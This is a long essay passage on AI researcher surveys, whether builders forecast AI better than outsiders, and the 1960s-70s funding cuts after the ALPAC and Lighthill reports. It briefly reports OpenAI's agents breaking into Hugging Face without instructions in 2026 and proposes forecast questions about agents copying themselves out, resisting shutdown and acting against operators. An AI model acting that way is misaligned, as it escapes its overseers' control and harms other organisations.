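Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh who studied the makers of nuclear missile guidance systems, proposed that people who build a technology are less sure of it than people one step away. The builders know about the faults and the judgment calls. Managers and users who depend on the technology see only the finished claims, so they are the most confident. People further away, or hostile to the project, are also doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty dips in the middle when plotted against distance from the technology.

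The idea would explain why chief executives sound surer about AI than the people who work for them. O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support it because the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain, but their paper doesn't show this. Ninety-five percent of their respondents said that their jobs mostly or somewhat involved AI, and the paper doesn't compare how sure the closest researchers were with how sure people one step away were. It does show that researchers have many different worries, but people can hold very different opinions while each is certain of their own.

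It isn't clear where UCL's respondents belong on the graph. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and most of these researchers work in universities, where they study or use models that other people made. They may be one step away themselves when predicting what the next frontier model will do, in which case they would be too confident, according to MacKenzie's theory.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted between 2012 and 2014 of people with some claim to AI expertise. Respondents in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, while ordinary technical researchers gave about 7%. Those further from technical work were more worried at the time. But these figures are not evidence about the trough, because someone who answers 20% may be no more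 sure of that estimate than someone who answers 7%.

The views of individual builders don't settle whether people closer to the technology are less certain about its risk. Geoffrey Hinton fits that theory when he says nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but Yann LeCun, who has been just as close to the technology for just as long, does not. A proper test would compare three groups: people who train frontier models, people who sell or use them, and people with no connection to them. It would ask each person for a range, such as 1% to 40%, because a range shows much more about their uncertainty than a single number like 10%. It would then compare the widths of the ranges across the groups.

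### What the surveys missed

The people who train frontier models are the hardest to reach. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' sample probably has too few of them, because the companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. After Coxon resigned, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found these people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, so their views may not represent those of frontier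 model developers in general.

The bigger problem is that UCL, Pew and AI Impacts all collected their answers in 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports on another survey from that period. It questioned 475 people, two-thirds of them academics, alongside a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They may still think so, but nobody should quote their answers as if they had seen the models of 2026.

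The trade publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of them said AGI already existed, while 52% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The survey is too small to show that opinion has shifted, but its mix of hope and alarm seems similar to that of earlier surveys.

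Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico on September 13 to 15. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that, on average, 12% agreed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while between 22% and 33%, depending on the country, saw very little risk or none. The 12% is not directly comparable to the researchers' 10%, because it is a share of people rather than a probability and because Public First ran the poll within a week of Coxon's post.

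A proper comparison would give researchers and the public the same questions in the same month. It would ask about extinction and disempowerment separately, and each question would set a deadline and state whether to assume that development continues at its present pace. The researchers would have to include staff at the frontier companies, with a guarantee that their employers could not see the answers. Surveying the people who answered in 2024 again would help, because with new respondents a higher number might only mean that a larger share of those who replied were worried. The survey could also ask researchers whether they had ever dropped a topic because of public controversy, which none of these surveys seems to have done.

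Whoever runs it should also publish quickly. In July 2025, Grace wrote in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results of the 2024 survey should be out soon, but they came out fourteen months later.

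## Whether builders forecast AI better than outsiders

Surveys record what AI researchers expect, but we can judge their accuracy only by what happens. People have been predicting the future of AI since the 1950s, and enough deadlines have passed that we can check some of the predictions. If builders have usually been more accurate than outsiders, that is a reason to trust them on predictions nobody can check yet.

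### When practice improves judgment

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expert intuition. Kahneman studied the mistakes people make when they trust their hunches, while Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose hunches are often superb. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*, they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a proper chance to learn its patterns. That takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable. Roulette players, for example, get instant feedback but can't learn to predict where the ball will land, even after decades of practice.

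Much of a builder's daily work gives quick, repeated feedback. An engineer who changes how a model trains can often see within days whether it makes fewer errors, and she may do this hundreds of times, so her hunch about whether the next change will work deserves considerable weight. She has had no such practice at forecasting human extinction. Forecasts of when AI will reach some new ability fall in between, because feedback often takes years to arrive and a forecaster gets only a few rounds of it in a career.

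None of this helps the outsiders, since a philosopher has had no more practice at predicting extinctions than an engineer has.

Research on political forecasting gives some reason to doubt that experts predict better than outsiders. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political experts over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that they were little more accurate than well-informed amateurs and less accurate than simple statistical rules. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

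### Dates for human-level AI

For a few years, the best evidence that experts had no advantage in forecasting AI was *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford and Kaj Sotala of MIRI. They examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and counted 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. They found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others put its arrival 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than non-experts.

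That comparison rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing how each person had reached a prediction. One entry in that column, "expert authority", seems to have meant either an expert who gave no reasons or a non-expert who relied on experts, so an expert who did give reasons ended up among the non-experts. Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

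Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". That difference doesn't show which group is more accurate, and most of the predicted dates are still in the future. As with the worried staff at Anthropic, the experts may also have held their beliefs before they gained their expertise.

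Published predictions are a poor sample of what a field believes, because people who expect a revolution are more likely to write about it. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI even by 2014. Their forecast looks much more accurate than the famous boasts of the period. Another reason for caution, given in AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, is that people who predict the arrival of "AI" sometimes have different events in mind.

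Asking everyone the same question avoids some of these problems. In a 2017 survey listed by AI Impacts, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked 200 AI experts and 548 non-experts when they expected human-level AI. The median expert gave it a 50% chance by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039. By 2024, the median researcher in AI Impacts' own survey had moved to 2042 on a similar question. If that date is about right, Walsh's non-experts made the better forecast, though it is hard to see what they could have known that the experts didn't.

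### Builders who named a date

Some builders have made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of scans, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

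Hinton knew what a neural network could learn from images, but he was in a much worse position to know what else radiologists do, how hospitals buy software, or who is liable when the software misses a tumor.

Dario Amodei's best-known forecast is harder to judge. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was not true of the software industry as a whole, but in October Amodei said that it was true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, or whether code counts as written by AI when a programmer has rewritten half of it.

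Builders have also erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that no machine, not even "GPT-5000," would ever learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly, which anyone could check, though LeCun can still argue that they don't understand tables.

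Anyone could easily collect enough stories like these to make either builders or outsiders look foolish. The stories show that people who build AI can still make large errors, but they don't show whether outsiders make fewer.

### The 2022 tournament

Comparing builders' forecasts with outsiders' requires giving both groups the same questions, recording their probabilities and waiting for the outcomes. Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, collected such forecasts from June to October 2022. They recruited 80 superforecasters, who have top records in scored forecasting contests but usually aren't specialists in the subject, and 89 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other sources of danger.

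Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Many forecasters thought that was very unlikely because so many people live on small islands or deep in forests, and AI builders have no special knowledge of that.

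Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views, even though the organizers offered money for persuading other participants.

The tournament compares builders with outsiders only roughly. The organizers chose experts by their publications and work history, so an AI specialist could be someone who studies AI risk and has never trained a model. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Some of the eightfold gap may therefore come from which experts chose to join and stay through months of argument about extinction risk.

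Superforecasters are equally unrepresentative of outsiders, because very few of the philosophers, senators and columnists who talk about AI have ever had their predictions scored.

### Scoring one prediction

In July 2025 AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

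The usual measure of such a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955
- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

Both scores are very poor. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports averages of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 on a different set of questions. The experts did better on the Olympiad question, but someone who gave every proposed AI achievement a 100% chance would have scored a perfect 0 on that question.

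We can't tell from one event which group forecasts better, because even a very good forecaster who says 2.3% should expect the event to happen about once in every 43 such forecasts. Suppose the organizers had asked about 20 equally surprising achievements, and the superforecasters had answered 2.3% and the experts 8.6% every time. If one of the 20 happened, the superforecasters would have an average Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.048 and the experts 0.049, so the superforecasters would do slightly better. If two happened, the scores would be 0.096 and 0.090, and the experts would do better. The higher forecast scores better only if more than about 5.5% of the events happen, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

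Builders and outsiders also have to be compared on the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so we can only judge forecasters relative to each other.

### How the two groups did

By 2025 the organizers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four were about what AI systems would achieve. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

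| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, in forecasts last changed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The specialists' smaller errors are some evidence that they knew something about AI progress that good generalists didn't. The evidence is weaker than it seems from their being closer on all four questions, because the same improvement in language models drove all four results, and anyone a bit more hopeful about language models in 2022 would have been closer every time.

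Another possible explanation is that people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and in AI they happened to be right. The experts were also more hopeful than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology, where this made them less accurate. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tons that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

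Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had almost identical accuracy. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about as well as the bottom 3% of tournament participants. A person without technical training can match the specialists, but the outsiders who did so had already forecast well in earlier contests, and the public's scores suggest that outsiders in general would do worse.

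Individually, neither kind of forecaster beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but still did not beat extending the trend. Brooks's warning about the 160,000-gigabyte iPod is a good reason not to extend a trend forever, but over two or three years, doing so has often been more accurate than relying on an expert.

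*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, covers a survey that asked people how AI would score on several tests by the end of 2025. The median forecast was about right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. After reading the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI guessed that the Cybench forecast was too low partly because respondents had considered how hard the test sounded instead of extending the existing trend.

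### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, every few months. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the claims of AI company heads that superintelligence was imminent. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, so a single figure for what experts expect leaves out much of both.

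The panel seems to be underestimating AI progress again, as it did in 2022. It gave low forecasts for AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems by 2030. The Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on such questions and examine their views on other questions, which is more useful than ranking whole professions.

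By June 2026, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did on at least one question. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts. Disbelief in AI progress is therefore no longer a good reason to discount superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk.

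People who forecast AI for a living have also changed their predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that both moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that their group's dates had since moved slightly earlier still. They publish and explain each change, which few people on any side of this debate do. But their forecasts have moved back and forth within two years, so the exact dates are a poor basis for life plans.

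So far, the panel of experts has mostly predicted slower AI progress than occurred, while some company heads have predicted faster progress than occurred. Someone who had chosen a forecast midway between the two would have been reasonably accurate, even without knowing how to build AI systems.

### From test scores to extinction

The organizers found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about each long-term risk. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so accuracy on questions like the Olympiad result doesn't help us decide whose view on extinction to trust.

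This is partly because the questions barely covered what the two sides disagree about. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AGI, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human workers, arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the domain experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold. These ratios are rough, because the follow-up question didn't require AI to be the cause of extinction and only about 20 experts answered it. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be about what would happen after AGI arrived, and a mathematics score is very weak evidence about that.

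Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence to confirm what they already believe when nobody can prove them wrong. This fits the forecasts of the participants most worried about AI, which were extreme for the long term but not the short term. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The explanation may be right, but someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it is very capable, and then suddenly dangerous, should also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. The explanation also applies to people who aren't worried, since a superforecaster who says 0.38% is just as safe from being proved wrong.

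Waiting until 2100 won't settle which group forecast extinction better. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it does, the superforecasters' 0.38% will get a Brier score of 0.000014 and the experts' 3% will get 0.0009, a difference less than a hundredth of the one on the Olympiad question. Someone who started out thinking the two forecasts equally credible would have almost no reason to change their mind, because the experts also thought survival was 97% likely.

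In any case, forecasts of such small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the organizers surveyed the public, the median answer on extinction was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. An employee of the Institute thought wording would sway experts and superforecasters less, and it probably does, but it would have to sway them far less for the difference between 0.38% and 3% to mean much. Partly for this reason, some critics say governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers.

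### Questions that would separate the groups

A question is useful only if people who are worried and people who aren't answer it differently, and most of the obvious questions don't meet this condition. When the organizers compared the tournament's most and least worried participants on 45 short-term indicators, they found surprisingly high agreement. The June 2026 panel has the same problem. Experts predicted that the longest tasks AI would manage with 80% success by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours long, and superforecasters predicted 3.5, so both groups will score almost equally well whatever the answer is.

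The experts and superforecasters did disagree on one question from 2022, whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will look better, but the result depends on one philosopher's opinion, and AGI could arrive without causing harm.

Better questions would cover the steps between a capable machine and a catastrophe. Forecasters could estimate the chance that within two years a company's AI agents will copy themselves to outside computers without permission, that they will keep running for more than a week after the company tries to stop them, or that an AI system acting against its operators' wishes will cause at least 100 deaths. They could also estimate how likely a company is to withdraw a profitable model after an incident. If someone had asked both groups in 2025 whether a leading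 lab's agents would break into another company without instructions before the end of 2026, we could have checked their answers against the attack on Hugging Face.

Some of the most important questions are conditional. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast progress would become, and how it would affect society, in several hypothetical situations. These questions are much closer to the real disagreement than questions about exam scores. But nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true, so a study would need many conditions, including some likely to be met within a year or two.

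To test builders in particular, the organizers would need to recruit people who train frontier models and group them separately from people who study AI risk or run AI companies. They would also need a group of prominent outsiders, including people who are sure that AI will lead to doom and people who are sure it won't.

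## When outside criticism cut AI funding: 1966 to 1974

When John McCarthy worried in 1976 about what senators might do with Joseph Weizenbaum's book, he had recent funding losses in mind. Twice in the previous ten years, a government had commissioned a report on some part of AI, received a harsh one, and then cut its spending sharply. These two episodes are the strongest evidence in the field's history that critics can restrict research. But both reports criticized AI for not working rather than for being dangerous.

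### Machine translation in the United States

In the 1950s the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation began paying for research on computer translation, mainly of Russian scientific papers. By 1963 the agencies wanted advice on this research, and at their request the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired the committee.

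Pierce was an outsider to machine translation, but the criticism came partly from researchers who had given up on their own field. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that two of Pierce's colleagues, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, and that a third, Alan Perlis, was an AI researcher. The other members were a psychologist and two linguists, one of whom soon resigned.

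The committee began by asking whether the government was short of translations. It wasn't. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a federal translation office, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) then compared human translation with the Air Force's machine system, whose output human editors had to correct:

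| | Machine translation, corrected by editors | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 words | $36 | $40 by government staff, $33 on contract, $16 from JPRS |
| Time | 109 days for an average document | 15 days for 50 pages from JPRS |
| Readers' comprehension of physics papers | 13% lower than with human translation | The standard for comparison |

Comprehension was 29% lower without the editors. In Hutchins's (2014) summary of the verdict, the machine was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive. The first two points are fair, but the machine cost twice as much only when compared with JPRS. It was slightly cheaper than the government's own staff. JPRS charged by the English word, while the other prices are per Russian word. English usually needs more words to say the same thing, so the real gap between the machine and JPRS was somewhat smaller.

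One of ALPAC's comparisons was unfair. It printed clumsy machine translations of an article on space biology beside neat sentences from a 1954 demonstration, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and said the older translations were more readable. But the 1954 program could handle only a small set of sentences its makers had prepared.

ALPAC still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science and to pay for practical help for human translators, such as automatic glossaries. Reviewers at the Academy were afraid that funders would read the report as a reason to stop everything, so Pierce added a statement proposing $2.5 million to $3 million a year for research at four or five centers. By ALPAC's count, the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years, or about $2 million a year, so Pierce was asking for a larger annual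 budget for different work.

The reviewers were right to worry. According to Hutchins, the report stopped substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and left researchers almost ashamed to admit an interest in it. When Nelson (1967) covered the report for Science, only a few American institutions still had projects. The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected* says that the National Science Foundation gave the subject no further attention until 1985, though some support continued.

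However, government support had started to shrink before ALPAC published its report. Government-supported projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown, whose system the report criticized by name, received nothing after 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The agencies had set up the committee because they were already unhappy with progress, so they might well have cut funding without its report. But they would have found the cuts harder to explain, and the field's reputation might have recovered sooner.

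### Lighthill's survey

Britain's Science Research Council was the main funder of university science, and by 1971 it was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The group at Edinburgh also wanted an expensive American computer. The Council had plenty of specialist advice, but its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an independent view from someone outside AI who had worked across several sciences. He chose James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician famous for his work on fluids and aircraft noise.

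Lighthill described his report as the impression of a lay person after two months of reading and asking questions. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found his expenses in the archives, which covered 39 days at £12.60 a day. Agar also shows that the Council suggested a direction to this supposedly independent reviewer before he began, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) links this to the Council's worries about cost. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so researchers looking for general principles of intelligence were unlikely to impress him.

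There was a decent argument for using an outsider. In *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, a discussion of the affair by Sparck Jones and Lam from about 1990, Martin Lam mostly sided with Lighthill and asked who else could have judged the field. He thought that people applying for public money should not decide whether their own subject deserves it. That is a good reason to appoint an outside judge, but it doesn't justify giving him a hint about the verdict.

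In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as programs to recognize speech or work out the structure of a molecule. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which he also called building robots. It covered programs that imitated a human ability but weren't useful themselves and didn't explain how people do it.

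Lighthill found some respectable work in automation, but only where programmers had built in a lot of human knowledge about a narrow subject. Ordinary engineering often did better, for example in landing aircraft automatically. Brain research had helped psychologists discard unworkable theories. Lighthill thought the attempt to bridge the two fields had failed, and that a general-purpose intelligent program was as remote as ever.

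He blamed what mathematicians call the combinatorial explosion. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, a program looking two turns ahead must consider 900 possibilities. At four turns there are 810,000, and at six there are 729 million. Faster computers don't help much when the work grows like this, and real life offers far more choices than chess.

The Council published the survey with comments from four other scientists. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that category B should stand for basic research, whose aim was to discover how intelligent behavior is possible. Without it, he said, the other two categories would run short of ideas and trained people. But he thought Britain had little first-class work of this kind, and that much of it was about seven years behind the Americans. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill.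 Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh agreed about the technology but wanted more work on how people think and less on the brain's wiring. Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh's work on robots, complained that Lighthill was unqualified and too hasty. Agar found that Lighthill's map of the field closely resembled one that Michie himself had drawn for the Council in the 1960s, with two large areas and an uncertain bridge between them.

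### McCarthy's answer

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the science that AI researchers were trying to do. They wanted to know how problems can be solved, regardless of who or what solves them. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Someone who thinks research must either be useful or explain the brain will see no point in this work, and McCarthy thought Lighthill had missed this aim completely.

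He also responded to the example of the landing system. The system worked, he said, because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and the runway was straight and clear. Landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would require AI, though he admitted that AI was nowhere near ready to do this.

McCarthy was nearly as hard on his own field as Lighthill had been. He complained that researchers would get a computer to do something new and announce it in a paper without explaining how the program worked or what anyone could learn from it. He said some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed, and he wished they would be more guarded. Overall, he judged that AI had been "only moderately successful". He and Lighthill disagreed far more about whether the research was worth continuing than about what the programs could do.

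In June 1973 the BBC showed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, in which Lighthill and three opponents, McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory, argued about whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. The report had already been out for months, and Nils Nilsson and ten other American researchers had written to Flowers about it in May. The debate is the most famous part of the episode, but it probably had little effect on funding, because Flowers and his Council made the funding decisions and had read the report long before the broadcast.

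### What Britain lost

Lighthill did not propose an amount to cut, and the Council removed his comments on particular British groups from the published version. But according to a later introduction, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI, including at the Council, that lasted almost a decade.

Edinburgh and Sussex had been the two main centers of British AI research before the report. Histories of AI often say that the research survived at only two or three universities, usually naming these two and sometimes Essex, which makes the decline sound more drastic than it was. The heaviest loss was Edinburgh's work on robots, and Michie was sidelined in a department he had helped to create.

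Some of that was due to quarrels at Edinburgh. Gregory had already left for Bristol, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex in 1974. Lighthill later blamed both departures on difficulties within the group. Other departments with heavy teaching loads resented the AI researchers, who taught little and got a lot of publicity. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by letting the university reorganize it. He had an obvious reason to believe this, but a review that year by Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer did recommend giving Edinburgh more staff and better facilities.

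Government funding for British AI returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a five-year plan for computing research costing about £350 million, which called AI "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The government was largely responding to Japan's announcement of an ambitious project to build intelligent computers, and its fear of falling behind did more for British AI than ten years of rebuttals to Lighthill.

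### Why the Americans cut too

American funders had their own reasons for cutting AI research in the 1970s, although people sometimes blame Lighthill for a worldwide "AI winter" that decade. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed an amendment by Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, that barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress weakened the rule a year later, but officials remained cautious. This mattered a great deal to AI because the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had been funding the leading laboratories with few conditions. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972, becoming DARPA, and over the next few years it increasingly wanted to know what the military would get for its money.

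The researchers had also promised too much. DARPA spent five years and about $15 million on speech-understanding programs. By 1976 one of them could handle a vocabulary of about a thousand words, but it was slow and accepted only a limited range of grammar, and DARPA did not pay for a second round. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was then a Stanford student, later recalled that researchers who had failed to deliver on their promises felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more.

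A later slump suggests that AI can lose its money without an official critic, since no commissioned report like Lighthill's caused it. Lam quotes a July 1990 Wall Street Journal report saying that market researchers had once predicted $4 billion in annual AI sales by that year, but that the estimate had fallen to a few hundred million. An American newsletter called this an AI winter too.

### Dreyfus and *Perceptrons*

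Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, criticized AI research harshly from outside the field, but his criticism did not cut its funding. He spent part of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked mostly for the Air Force. His 1965 RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success led them to believe they would eventually turn lead into gold. In 1972 he expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that people rely on bodily skill and a background sense of what matters, which nobody can write down as a list of rules.

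The researchers were furious with Dreyfus. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, and many people were delighted when a chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967. Weizenbaum recalled being the only person in AI who would have lunch with him. Yet nobody has shown that any agency canceled a grant because of Dreyfus, and ARPA continued to support AI at MIT for years after his paper came out. RAND had asked for his opinion, but it wasn't deciding whether to fund any laboratory.

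By contrast, *Perceptrons* (1969) was criticism from inside the field, written by Papert and Marvin Minsky, two leading AI researchers. The book examined a simple kind of neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had developed at Cornell with Navy funding. Minsky and Papert proved that such networks could never perform certain tasks, however long they trained.

The simplest example is a lamp that should be on when exactly one of two switches is on. A basic perceptron gives each switch a weight, *a* and *b*, adds the weights of the switches that are on, and lights the lamp if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. With both switches off, the total is 0 and the lamp must stay dark, so *t* cannot be less than 0. Each switch must light the lamp on its own, so *a* and *b* must both be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t*, so the lamp also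 lights when both switches are on, whatever the weights.

A network with another layer can do it easily, but at the time nobody had a good way to train one, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would not produce interesting results. Research on neural networks shrank for more than a decade afterwards. Historians disagree about how much the book contributed, since interest was already falling and Rosenblatt died in 1971. Minsky and Papert also favored a rival approach that competed for the same money. Even so, these two insiders probably made the period's most damaging mistake about what AI could become.

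### How the critics' forecasts turned out

ALPAC and Lighthill were mostly right about the machines of their day. Lighthill was also a better forecaster than some of the people he wrote about. He didn't believe the respected scientists who told him that a general-purpose intelligence might exist in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that a chess program would beat the Scottish master David Levy by 1978.

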